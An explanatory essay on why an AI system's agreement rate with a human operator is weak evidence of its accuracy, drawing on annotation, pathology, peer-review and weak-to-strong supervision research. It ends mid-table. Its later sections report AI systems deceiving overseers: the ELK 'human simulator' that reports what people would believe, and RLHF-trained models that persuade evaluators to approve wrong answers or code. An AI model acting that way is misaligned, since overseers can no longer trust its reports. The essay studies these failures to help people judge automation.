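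Boguslav and Cohen also looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The tasks included finding heart attacks in medical records and spotting lies in recordings of trials. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. Most of these scores were F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of items that should be flagged that the system does flag). The comparison is a little loose, because F1 and kappa are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero.

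*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports simulations that scored people and a model with the same measure. Two simulated annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other.

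A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it is more consistent than the people it learned from. Suppose each clerk independently holds a certain type of invoice 80% of the time. Two clerks will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a system that always holds these invoices will agree with each clerk 80% of the time.

Richie and colleagues also varied the set-up. The model's advantage grew when the two annotators had different thresholds, because it learned a compromise between them, and shrank when the model lacked information that the annotators used. The model still had an advantage in 46 of the 54 combinations they tried. They suspect that the belief in a ceiling persisted partly because older models were too crude to reach it, and partly because agreement and model performance tend to rise together.

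*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a current model. An AI judge that scored chatbots for flattery agreed with the consensus of five human raters with a kappa of 0.78, while the raters agreed with one another much less. The evidence is weak because Keough was one of the raters and three of them were family members.

So the usual claim that human agreement sets a ceiling on a system's score is wrong. But a score above human agreement doesn't show that the system is correct. In the simulations of Richie and colleagues, a model can learn only the annotators' shared tendency. The arithmetic for the invoices that clerks hold 80% of the time would be the same if those invoices were good and holding them was a mistake.

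The operator's own accuracy does set a limit, since a system that agrees with a clerk more often than the clerk is right must be repeating some of the clerk's mistakes. Two of the statements that Boguslav and Cohen quote make the milder claim that human agreement limits how well researchers can *measure* performance, which is partly right. If a clerk is 90% accurate, a system that agrees with that clerk 90% of the time could be perfect or could be right only 80% of the time.

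### Tests for replacing annotators with models

Researchers increasingly use language models as annotators, and some have developed formal tests of whether a model can replace a person. These tests are close to what the manager needs. They also compare the model's performance with a person's, which helps show whether 85% agreement is high or low for the task.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one annotator and checks, for each item, whether the model's answer or that annotator's is closer to the other annotators' answers. Ties count in favour of both. The researcher then tests statistically whether the model does at least as well as that annotator, within a set margin. The researcher repeats this for each annotator, and the model passes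 if it meets this standard for at least half of them.

The test allows a margin because models are cheaper than people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so the test is most lenient when the humans are most expensive. That may suit a researcher with a limited budget. For a decision on autonomy, the consequences of mistakes matter more than the cost of labelling, and Calderon and colleagues do list those consequences among the factors to consider when choosing the margin.

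On nine of the ten data sets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompting. The results varied within tasks. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether the lesion was asymmetrical.

The test uses the annotators' collective answer in place of the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, on tasks with fixed categories, a model achieves a perfect score by always predicting the majority vote. If most annotators miss a forged invoice, a model that catches it scores worse than one that misses it too. They also warn that a model can pass more easily against weak annotators, so researchers should always report how well the humans agreed.

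Rare answers cause problems here too. In one data set, people rated summaries for factual consistency and gave the top mark 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 passed on consistency, scoring much higher than the other models, because it also gave mostly top marks. Across the whole data set, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at only 0.12.

Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for when only one expert is available, as is usual with an operator. The researcher treats the expert's labels as correct and recruits less skilled people to see whether they or the model match the expert better. If the system passed, the manager would know that it predicts the clerk better than a group of novices can, but not how often the clerk is right.

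*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works when different people have labelled different items. The test replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is clearly below 10%. Of 201 pairings of a model with a data set, 71 passed with the standard prompt and 95 with whichever prompt worked best. Every model passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when labelling persuasiveness.

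One of Omar and colleagues' data sets, of small photographs, came with an answer key. Human annotators were 94% accurate on it. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can track accuracy when people are nearly always right. The researchers say that it can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators. They also found that a model answering at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2.

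A model can also pass while disagreeing with a particular group of annotators. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators in a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed, but three of the four failed when the comparison included only Latinx annotators. Plank (2022) objects in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that treating such differences as noise assumes there is one true answer.

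### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

Suppose the clerk and the system both block an invoice, the clerk because the bank details have changed and the system because the amount is unusually large. An agreement rate counts this as a match, but they will disagree on the next forged invoice if the amount is ordinary.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, compared both verdicts and reasons. They tested how language models behave under pressure, for example whether a model keeps to a correct assessment when a user claims to be an expert. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5. To validate the judge, they had five people score each of 50 conversations and tick which good and bad behaviours from a checklist had occurred.

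The judge did well on the scores, with a correlation of 0.84 with the average human score. The human raters' own alpha was 0.73. The judge did much worse on the checklist, where its F1 against what most raters had ticked was 0.69 for good behaviours and 0.11 for bad ones. The judge and the raters often gave a conversation similar scores but identified different faults in it. Petrova and Burden suggest that unclear criteria or the design of the rating form may be partly responsible. Only 8 of the 50 conversations were clear failures, so the figure for bad behaviours may also rest on few examples.

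Reducing a judgement to two options loses information even with only one judge. Keough found that an AI judge's verdict on whether a chatbot had refused a request explained only 29% of the variation in the same judge's scores for flattery.

People often differ in their reasons too, and in peer review they also differ in their verdicts. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In their own study of the content of reviews, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. A manager who finds that the system and the clerk give different reasons should therefore check how often two clerks would give the same reasons before blaming the system.

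## How often operators err, and in which cases

What an agreement rate can show depends on how often the operator is right, and until now the manager has had an auditor's figure for that. Researchers have run similar audits on doctors, scientists and insurance staff. Some compare experts with a reference standard. Where none exists, researchers can give the same case to two experts separately. This still reveals something about error, because when two people give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If their agreement rate is A, then

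average error rate of the two ≥ (1 − A) / 2

If two clerks disagree on 10% of invoices, their average error rate must be at least 5%. It could be far higher, since they don't disagree when they make the same error.

### Pathologists against an expert panel

Doctors usually treat a pathologist's reading of a breast biopsy as the definitive diagnosis. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) tested how dependable these readings are. In the study, 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each read 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, one slide per biopsy, without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into four categories, from least to most serious: benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (cancerous cells confined to the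 milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three internationally recognised specialists set the reference standard by reading every slide independently and then meeting to settle their differences.

The pathologists matched the panel on 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Suppose an AI system agreed with a typical pathologist in this group on 90% of the same slides. If the panel is right, the two would give the same wrong diagnosis on at least 14.7% of slides, because they could both be right on at most 75.3%.

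The 24.7% is best read as a rate of disagreement with leading specialists on a difficult set of slides. The three specialists on the panel were unanimous on only 75% of the biopsies before their meetings, and their individual readings matched their final consensus 90.3% of the time. The researchers had no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did. In 17 cases where the panel had been divided, its verdict differed from the participants' most common diagnosis, but using the participants' diagnosis instead barely changed the results. The conditions were also harder than in normal practice, where a pathologist can look at several slides and ask a colleague.

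### Committees and underwriters who judge the same case

Peer review has no answer key, so the organisers of the NeurIPS conference compared reviewers with each other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they sent a random 10% of the papers submitted in 2021 to two separate committees, without telling either about the experiment. The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If each paper had one right decision, the committees were wrong on at least 11.5% of papers on average. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate as the real ones, would have disagreed on 35.1%.

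Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts these as agreements. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining 764 papers.

An earlier experiment at the 2014 conference produced a similar result, with different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited that conference seven years later, using citations as a rough reference standard. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, as they acknowledge, but the result suggests that an operator's accuracy can vary a lot within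 a single task. An AI system that reproduced these scores exactly would help screen out weak papers but would be little use for picking the most influential of the rest.

Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work, so *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates the same disagreement rate from public data on 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, between 2017 and 2025. Its statistical model separates the part of a score that reflects the paper from the part that reflects the reviewer, then simulates two committees for each paper. The estimate is 20–25%. This may be too low, because with four reviewers per paper, the usual number at NeurIPS in 2021, the model gives 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the experiment.

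Experts who set an amount of money can differ just as widely. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) made one insurance company's audit well known. In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman says the company wrote realistic versions of its specialists' everyday cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and had about 50 people put a dollar value on the same case. The auditors divided the difference between two underwriters' premiums by the average of the two. The median result was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, and for claims adjusters setting payouts it was 43%. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, and the median answer was 10%.

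A difference of 55% could mean that one underwriter asks for $725 and another for $1,275. Whatever the right premium is, at least one of them has missed it by $275 or more. Nobody knew the right premium, so we can't tell from the audit which one. But agreement with an operator clearly depends heavily on which operator is chosen, since a system that copied one underwriter perfectly would still typically differ from another by about 55%.

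### The same expert on two occasions

Some of the variation between experts arises because individual experts are inconsistent. People may answer the same problem differently when they don't recognise it as one they have seen before, according to a McKinsey Quarterly interview about the book *Noise*. To measure this directly in breast pathology, 49 pathologists reread the same 60 slides at least nine months after their first reading.

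| Diagnosis | Pathologist matched the panel | Two pathologists agreed | Same pathologist agreed with earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

For atypia, pathologists contradicted their own earlier reading of the same slide 47% of the time, while two different pathologists disagreed 57% of the time. Most of the disagreement between colleagues would apparently remain if one person had read every slide. If each slide has one right diagnosis, at least one of two conflicting readings must be wrong, so the average error rate for atypia is at least half of 47%, or 23.5%.

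An operator's inconsistency also limits how high a genuine agreement rate can go. A clerk who holds a certain type of invoice 80% of the time, like the clerks in the earlier example, will make the same decision again 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) after forgetting the first one. No system can match that clerk more than 80% of the time on average.

The general limit follows from the same sum. Call the operator's self-agreement S. On a single case, S is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible answer. One term in that sum is the square of the probability of the operator's most common answer, so this probability can't exceed the square root of S. No system can match the operator more often than that, and averaging over many cases preserves the limit:

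A ≤ √S

Pathologists rereading slides of atypia agreed with their own earlier readings 53% of the time, so no system could be expected to match a new reading of such slides more than 73% of the time. Where pathologists agree with themselves 84% of the time, the limit is 92%.

The manager can check a suspiciously high agreement rate by slipping some old invoices back into the clerk's pile and seeing how often the clerk repeats the earlier decision. If the system's agreement rate on invoices of that kind is well above the limit this implies, the system probably had access to the clerk's decisions, for example in its training data, or the clerk saw the system's answers before deciding. But a system that matches an inconsistent clerk on only 80% of invoices may be doing as well as any system could.

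If a clerk would hold an invoice this week but pay it next week, a match between the system and the clerk shows only that they made the same decision on one occasion. The manager would learn more from asking the clerk to decide the invoice several times, or from asking several clerks.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Developers often test AI systems against published sets of questions or images, and the "correct" answers in these sets usually record someone's decision too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's confident predictions, and crowd workers who checked them found that about half were wrong. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in the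 validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These are minimum figures because only flagged labels were checked.

If 6% of labels are wrong, any system that matches 97% of them must be repeating at least half of the mistakes.

A later audit covered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects that developers used for years to compare language models. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 5,700 of the questions. They estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contained an error, such as a wrong answer or an unclear question, but found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A developer who knew only the overall figure would not have known to distrust the virology score.

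### Where disagreement gathers

The pathologists' disagreements with the panel were just as uneven. The pathologists agreed with it on 96% of invasive cancers and 48% of atypia cases. Atypia made up 30% of the readings but about 63% of the disagreements. When they disagreed with the panel on atypia, the pathologists gave a less serious diagnosis about twice as often as a more serious one.

The pathologists had some sense of which slides were hard. They matched the panel on 62% of the readings they had rated as difficult and on 81% of the others. But they rated far more readings as easy, so more than half of the disagreements came from those. A company that relied on its operators to set aside the cases they found difficult would miss many of their errors.

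When a decision is rare, a high agreement rate can also conceal disagreement, as the earlier example of blocked payments showed. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 could flag a paper for ethics review. Of the 882 papers that two committees both reviewed, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three were flagged by both. The committees agreed on 95.6% of the papers, but kappa was only 0.11. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag.

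AI systems tend to make more mistakes on cases that divide people. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) showed this for an earlier generation of language models in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 test items, most of which asked whether one sentence follows from another. The models were almost always right on items where people largely agreed, but did barely better than chance on the items that divided people most.

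Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in a French language exam. Raters place each essay on a six-level proficiency scale. For 961 of the essays, the exam body combined scores from 9 to 55 raters into a reference standard, and the researchers compared four scoring models with it. The raters' average rate of exact agreement was 78% on essays that all four models scored correctly, 66% on essays that only some got wrong, and 63% on essays that all four got wrong.

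The operators in this study often erred. When the researchers picked two raters at random for each essay, one set of scores matched the reference standard 59% of the time and the other 65%, compared with 67% for the best single model. Nearly all the human errors were by one level, which may matter little in a classroom but can decide an application for citizenship or residence.

In both language studies, the reference standard comes from the raters, so it is least certain on the cases where they disagree most. Some of the models' apparent errors on those cases may be defensible answers. The pattern is still a problem for a decision on autonomy, because the operator's judgement is a weaker check on the cases where the system most needs one.

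### How an average hides the hard cases

Suppose 95% of the accounts department's invoices are easy and 5% are hard. The AI system agrees with the clerk on 99% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The overall agreement rate is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.9705

or 97%, the figure the manager started with. In 1,000 invoices, there are about 30 disagreements, and 20 of them fall among the 50 hard invoices.

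Agreement on the hard invoices barely affects the overall rate. If the system disagreed with the clerk on every one of them, overall agreement would still be 94%. A system that matched the clerk on only a fifth of the hard invoices would meet a 95% threshold, like the one the Cloud Security Alliance applies to accepted recommendations.

Whether this matters depends on which cases do the most harm when they are decided wrongly. An easy invoice might be a $100 stationery bill, and a hard one a $10,000 request from a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The manager can therefore weight each case by how much a mistake would cost.

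| Cost of a mistake on a hard case compared with an easy one | Share of the possible harm that lies in hard cases | Agreement weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 97% |
| 10 times as high | 34% | 86% |
| 100 times as high | 84% | 66% |

The rows differ only in how much mistakes on hard invoices cost; the system and its record are the same in each. If all mistakes cost the same, 97% is a fair summary of the agreement between the system and the clerk. If mistakes on hard invoices cost 100 times as much as other mistakes, agreement weighted by cost is only about two-thirds.

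The record is also much weaker evidence of the system's accuracy on hard invoices. Suppose the clerk is right on 99% of the easy invoices and 70% of the hard ones. With only two options, pay or hold, the system's accuracy must be between 98% and 100% on the easy invoices, but on the hard ones it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, much worse or much better than the clerk's.

A small sample also makes agreement on hard invoices difficult to estimate. The manager's 100 invoices would include about five hard ones, with perhaps three matches. The 95% confidence interval for three out of five runs from 23% to 88%. To see 100 hard invoices, the manager would have to wait for about 2,000 invoices in total, or deliberately pick out hard ones and report them separately.

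The breast pathology research is a real example of the same effect. Elmore and colleagues included many slides with atypia and DCIS so that they could measure agreement on them precisely. A follow-up analysis reweighted the results to match the mix of diagnoses among American women who have biopsies. Disagreement fell from one reading in four to about 8%, according to the trade publication G2 Intelligence, although the pathologists had not become better at recognising atypia. Both figures are correct for their own mix of cases, but the 8% would badly mislead a woman whose slide shows atypia.

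### Why the cases met later may be harder

The average is also a reliable guide only if the mix of cases stays the same after the system starts to act alone, and it may not. A cautious company starts a trial with its most routine suppliers. Clerks may pass strange invoices to a supervisor before anyone records a decision to compare with the system's. A three-month trial can miss the end of the financial year. Once fraudsters learn that nobody reads invoices below a certain amount, they have a reason to send more of them.

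Evaluators sometimes remove hard cases from their data. To build their main data set of 27,683 essays, Wilkens and colleagues discarded any essay on which the two raters disagreed and neither gave the level the candidate achieved overall. It is sensible to avoid training a model on unreliable scores, but a real exam has to score those candidates too. The smaller set of 961 essays, which the exam body chose to resemble a real sitting as closely as possible, is a better guide to live use. Even so, Wilkens and colleagues note that the exam keeps introducing new essay questions, which could affect the models, and that human raters are still needed to spot off-topic answers.

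In peer review, a change in the mix of papers can make reviewers appear to disagree more. In Huang's data, the share of ICLR papers withdrawn before a decision rose from zero in 2017 to 25.3% in 2025, though the 2017 data may omit withdrawals. Authors mostly withdraw papers that look likely to be rejected, and these tend to be easier to decide. Among the remaining papers, estimated disagreement between simulated committees of two rose by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The change in which papers remained therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent rise.

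The same thing could happen to the accounts department in a single month. If hard invoices rose from 5% to 15% of the total, overall agreement would drop from 97% to 93%, and disagreements would rise from about 30 to about 69 per 1,000 invoices, even though neither the system nor the clerk had changed. Nobody would see the drop if the clerk had stopped making separate decisions by then.

A manager can guard against this by granting autonomy for one type of case at a time, as Utah's pilots do in treating prescription renewals separately from escalations. This approach helps only if someone can recognise the type in advance. New suppliers are easy to identify, but an invoice skilfully forged to look routine will be grouped with the easy cases.

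### When a hard case has no single right answer

All of these error rates assume that each case has a right answer, but some hard cases may not have one. Breast tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous, and the boundaries between diagnoses are partly a matter of convention. Medical Xpress' *Pathologists often disagree on breast biopsy results when diagnosing DCIS* (2016) reports that the pathology researchers described high-risk lesions that are not yet invasive as a grey area where there isn't always a right or wrong diagnosis. On this view, a pathologist who reads the same slide as atypia in March and as benign in December may not have made a mistake either time. The system's 60% agreement on hard invoices would then be no evidence against it.

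After the 2021 NeurIPS decisions, the organisers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the member said that the paper was borderline and that there had been no real disagreement. In 45% the member stood by the original decision, and in 7% the member thought the other committee had been right. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when the organisers counted two decisions as consistent if one committee had marked its own as a close call that could move towards the other's.

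The objection explains a good part of the disagreement, but far from all of it. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, which is unlikely to happen with papers that everyone found borderline. People's reluctance to change their minds may also have kept the 7% low.

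The manager can sort disagreements in a similar way by showing the clerk and a colleague the information behind each decision. If the clerk missed a change in the bank details and would otherwise have held the invoice, paying it was an error. If both people know all the facts and still differ on whether to pay a struggling supplier early, neither answer is a mistake. The manager shouldn't count such cases against the system when it disagrees with the clerk, or in its favour when it agrees.

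Autonomy can still change the outcome of these cases. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some variation between judges may be useful, because it can keep one type of paper from being disadvantaged every time. In a department with ten clerks, a supplier with borderline invoices will sometimes be paid early and sometimes not. If one AI system replaces all ten and always decides such invoices the same way, that supplier may never be paid early again, even though no single decision was wrong.

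## Experiments that separate imitation from correctness

When an invoice has a right answer, the manager needs to know whether the system works out that answer or predicts what the clerk will decide. Both methods lead to the same decision whenever the clerk is right, so the manager can tell them apart only on invoices the clerk gets wrong.

If the clerk is right on 99% of invoices, a system that always finds the right answer has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of matching the clerk 100 times in a row, while a perfect predictor of the clerk is certain to. A run of 100 matches is therefore weak evidence about which kind of system it is. If the clerk is right on only 90%, the chance for the system that is always right drops to about 1 in 38,000, and the same run is strong evidence of imitation.

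### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by choosing actions and predicting what a camera will show afterwards. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond or tamper with the camera. The system's developers therefore train a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

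Two different reporters would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the system has inferred about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If someone has tampered with the camera so skilfully that no person could tell, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

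Even if the people who label the training examples never make a mistake, training doesn't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because both reporters give the same answers. If the labellers make even one mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for a correct answer.

Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce a human simulator or some other reporter, and they look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator would seem to need only the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find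 plausible. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without being any more honest.

An invoice system could have the same fault. It might have access to bank records that the clerk never sees and that show an account belongs to a fraudster. If its training rewarded only matching the clerk, it could still approve a payment to that account.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

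Researchers can test how far trained systems behave like simulators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the operator's place. They trained this weak supervisor on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

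gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A student scores 0 if it imitates its supervisor perfectly and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. In a side experiment on photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2%, and a student trained on correct answers 74.9%. The first student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a score of about 0.42.

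On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap between itself and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in strength. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

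So the students copied the supervisor only in part. Their rate of agreement with it was often noticeably higher than its accuracy, which is possible only if they repeated some of its mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of these mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

Longer training could make the student copy more of the supervisor's errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training when the student was most accurate recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the supervisor's labels. Stopping at peak accuracy requires having the correct answers. A developer who adjusts an invoice system until it matches the clerk as often as possible is using the less effective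 rule of stopping at peak agreement.

The researchers also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels.

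How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes also depends on how easy they are to learn. In a simplified experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues used equally accurate sets of labels with different kinds of mistakes. Students that could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the mistakes were random, the students became much more accurate than their labels. Reidsma and Carletta found the same pattern with simulated annotators.

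The main results are limited as evidence about human operators. Small language models may make mistakes that are hard for a larger one to imitate, whereas an operator's habits may be easy to imitate for a model trained on vast amounts of human writing. Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may make weak supervision look better than it will be with people.

Researchers have since suggested several reasons why students don't simply copy their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the student's greater capacity, training rules that discourage it from fitting every detail, and stopping training before it absorbs the supervisor's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adds that a supervisor may have knowledge the student lacks. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students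 gained more where they and their supervisors had made different mistakes before training.

Goel and colleagues also looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model could get right after training on correct answers. Students trained on the supervisor's labels were right on 71.9% of these questions. The tasks have two options, so the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28%.

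Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the student often did worse than its supervisors when the new cases differed from the training cases. A system that outperformed the clerk during a trial could therefore do worse than the clerk once the mix of invoices changes.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The assumptions matter because a student can also disagree with its supervisor by getting more answers wrong.

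Telling these cases apart requires some correct answers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a class of mathematically simple students. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the student's answers are the same, and only the correct answers differ. The student is less accurate than the supervisor it learned from in one world and more accurate in the other. Without correct answers, any method for judging which of the two is more accurate will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

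*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent performance gap between models trained on weak supervisors' answers and models trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports nearly closing it in one case. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap on chat data. Nine Claude agents then worked on it for five days and recovered 97%. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could also send each idea to a server that scored it against the correct answers, which isn't possible for someone who has only a human operator's decisions.

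### Models of human judges

Psychologists had found much earlier that a model fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Each psychologist had rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings as a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores, without using the patients' diagnoses.

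Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses, using correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28, and the typical formula's predictions had 0.31. The most accurate psychologist scored 0.39 and the most accurate formula 0.43. Formulas were still generally better when he built them from a small set of patients and tested them on others.

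The formulas gained because the psychologists were inconsistent. Like a clerk's random slips, their day-to-day variations follow no pattern that a formula could learn. Goldberg used an equation that separates this effect from the others:

formula's correlation with the diagnoses = G × E

psychologist's correlation with the diagnoses = G × E × S + subtler skill

E is how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and G is how closely the psychologist's formula matches that sum. S is how well the formula predicts the psychologist's ratings. The last term covers any valid judgement that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination.

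For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46 and S was 0.77. The formula's correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Multiplying by S gives 0.24 for the psychologist, and subtler skill adds about 0.05. In this task, inconsistency lowered the psychologists' correlation slightly more than their subtler skill raised it.

Systematic bias survives because G appears in both lines. A psychologist who always gives too much weight to a misleading score passes that weight on to the formula. The typical formula had a correlation of 0.77 with the psychologist but 0.31 with the truth. The best weighted sum reached 0.46 with the truth, and the typical formula fell short of that only because its weights came from a psychologist. Correlations also would not reveal a general tendency to call too many patients psychotic, since they ignore any constant shift in the ratings.

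Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, and a formula fitted to these averages did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, leaving little for the formula to remove. Averaging can also reduce biases that differ between people. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) treats the error that remains after removing a person's inconsistency as personal bias, which only averaging with other people's judgements can remove. If all 29 psychologists misread a score in the same way, neither averaging nor the formula would help.

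### Training on approval

Many developers train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate the model's outputs, a separate model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that raters mistake for a right one earns as much reward as a right one.

This can raise approval in two ways. Write m for the share of the system's proposals that are right, a for the share of right proposals that the operator approves, and f for the share of wrong ones that the operator approves. Then

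approval rate = m × a + (1 − m) × f

Suppose 80% of the system's proposals are right, and the clerk approves 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then 82%. If the system learns to explain its proposals more persuasively and the clerk then approves 48% of the wrong ones, the rate rises to almost 86%, although the system is no more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this with real evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, with the option of running it on their own tests. The researchers could check the evaluators' decisions against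 correct answers from readers without a time limit and a much larger set of tests for each program.

They trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using ratings of similar answers and the other using people's general preferences between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

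| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
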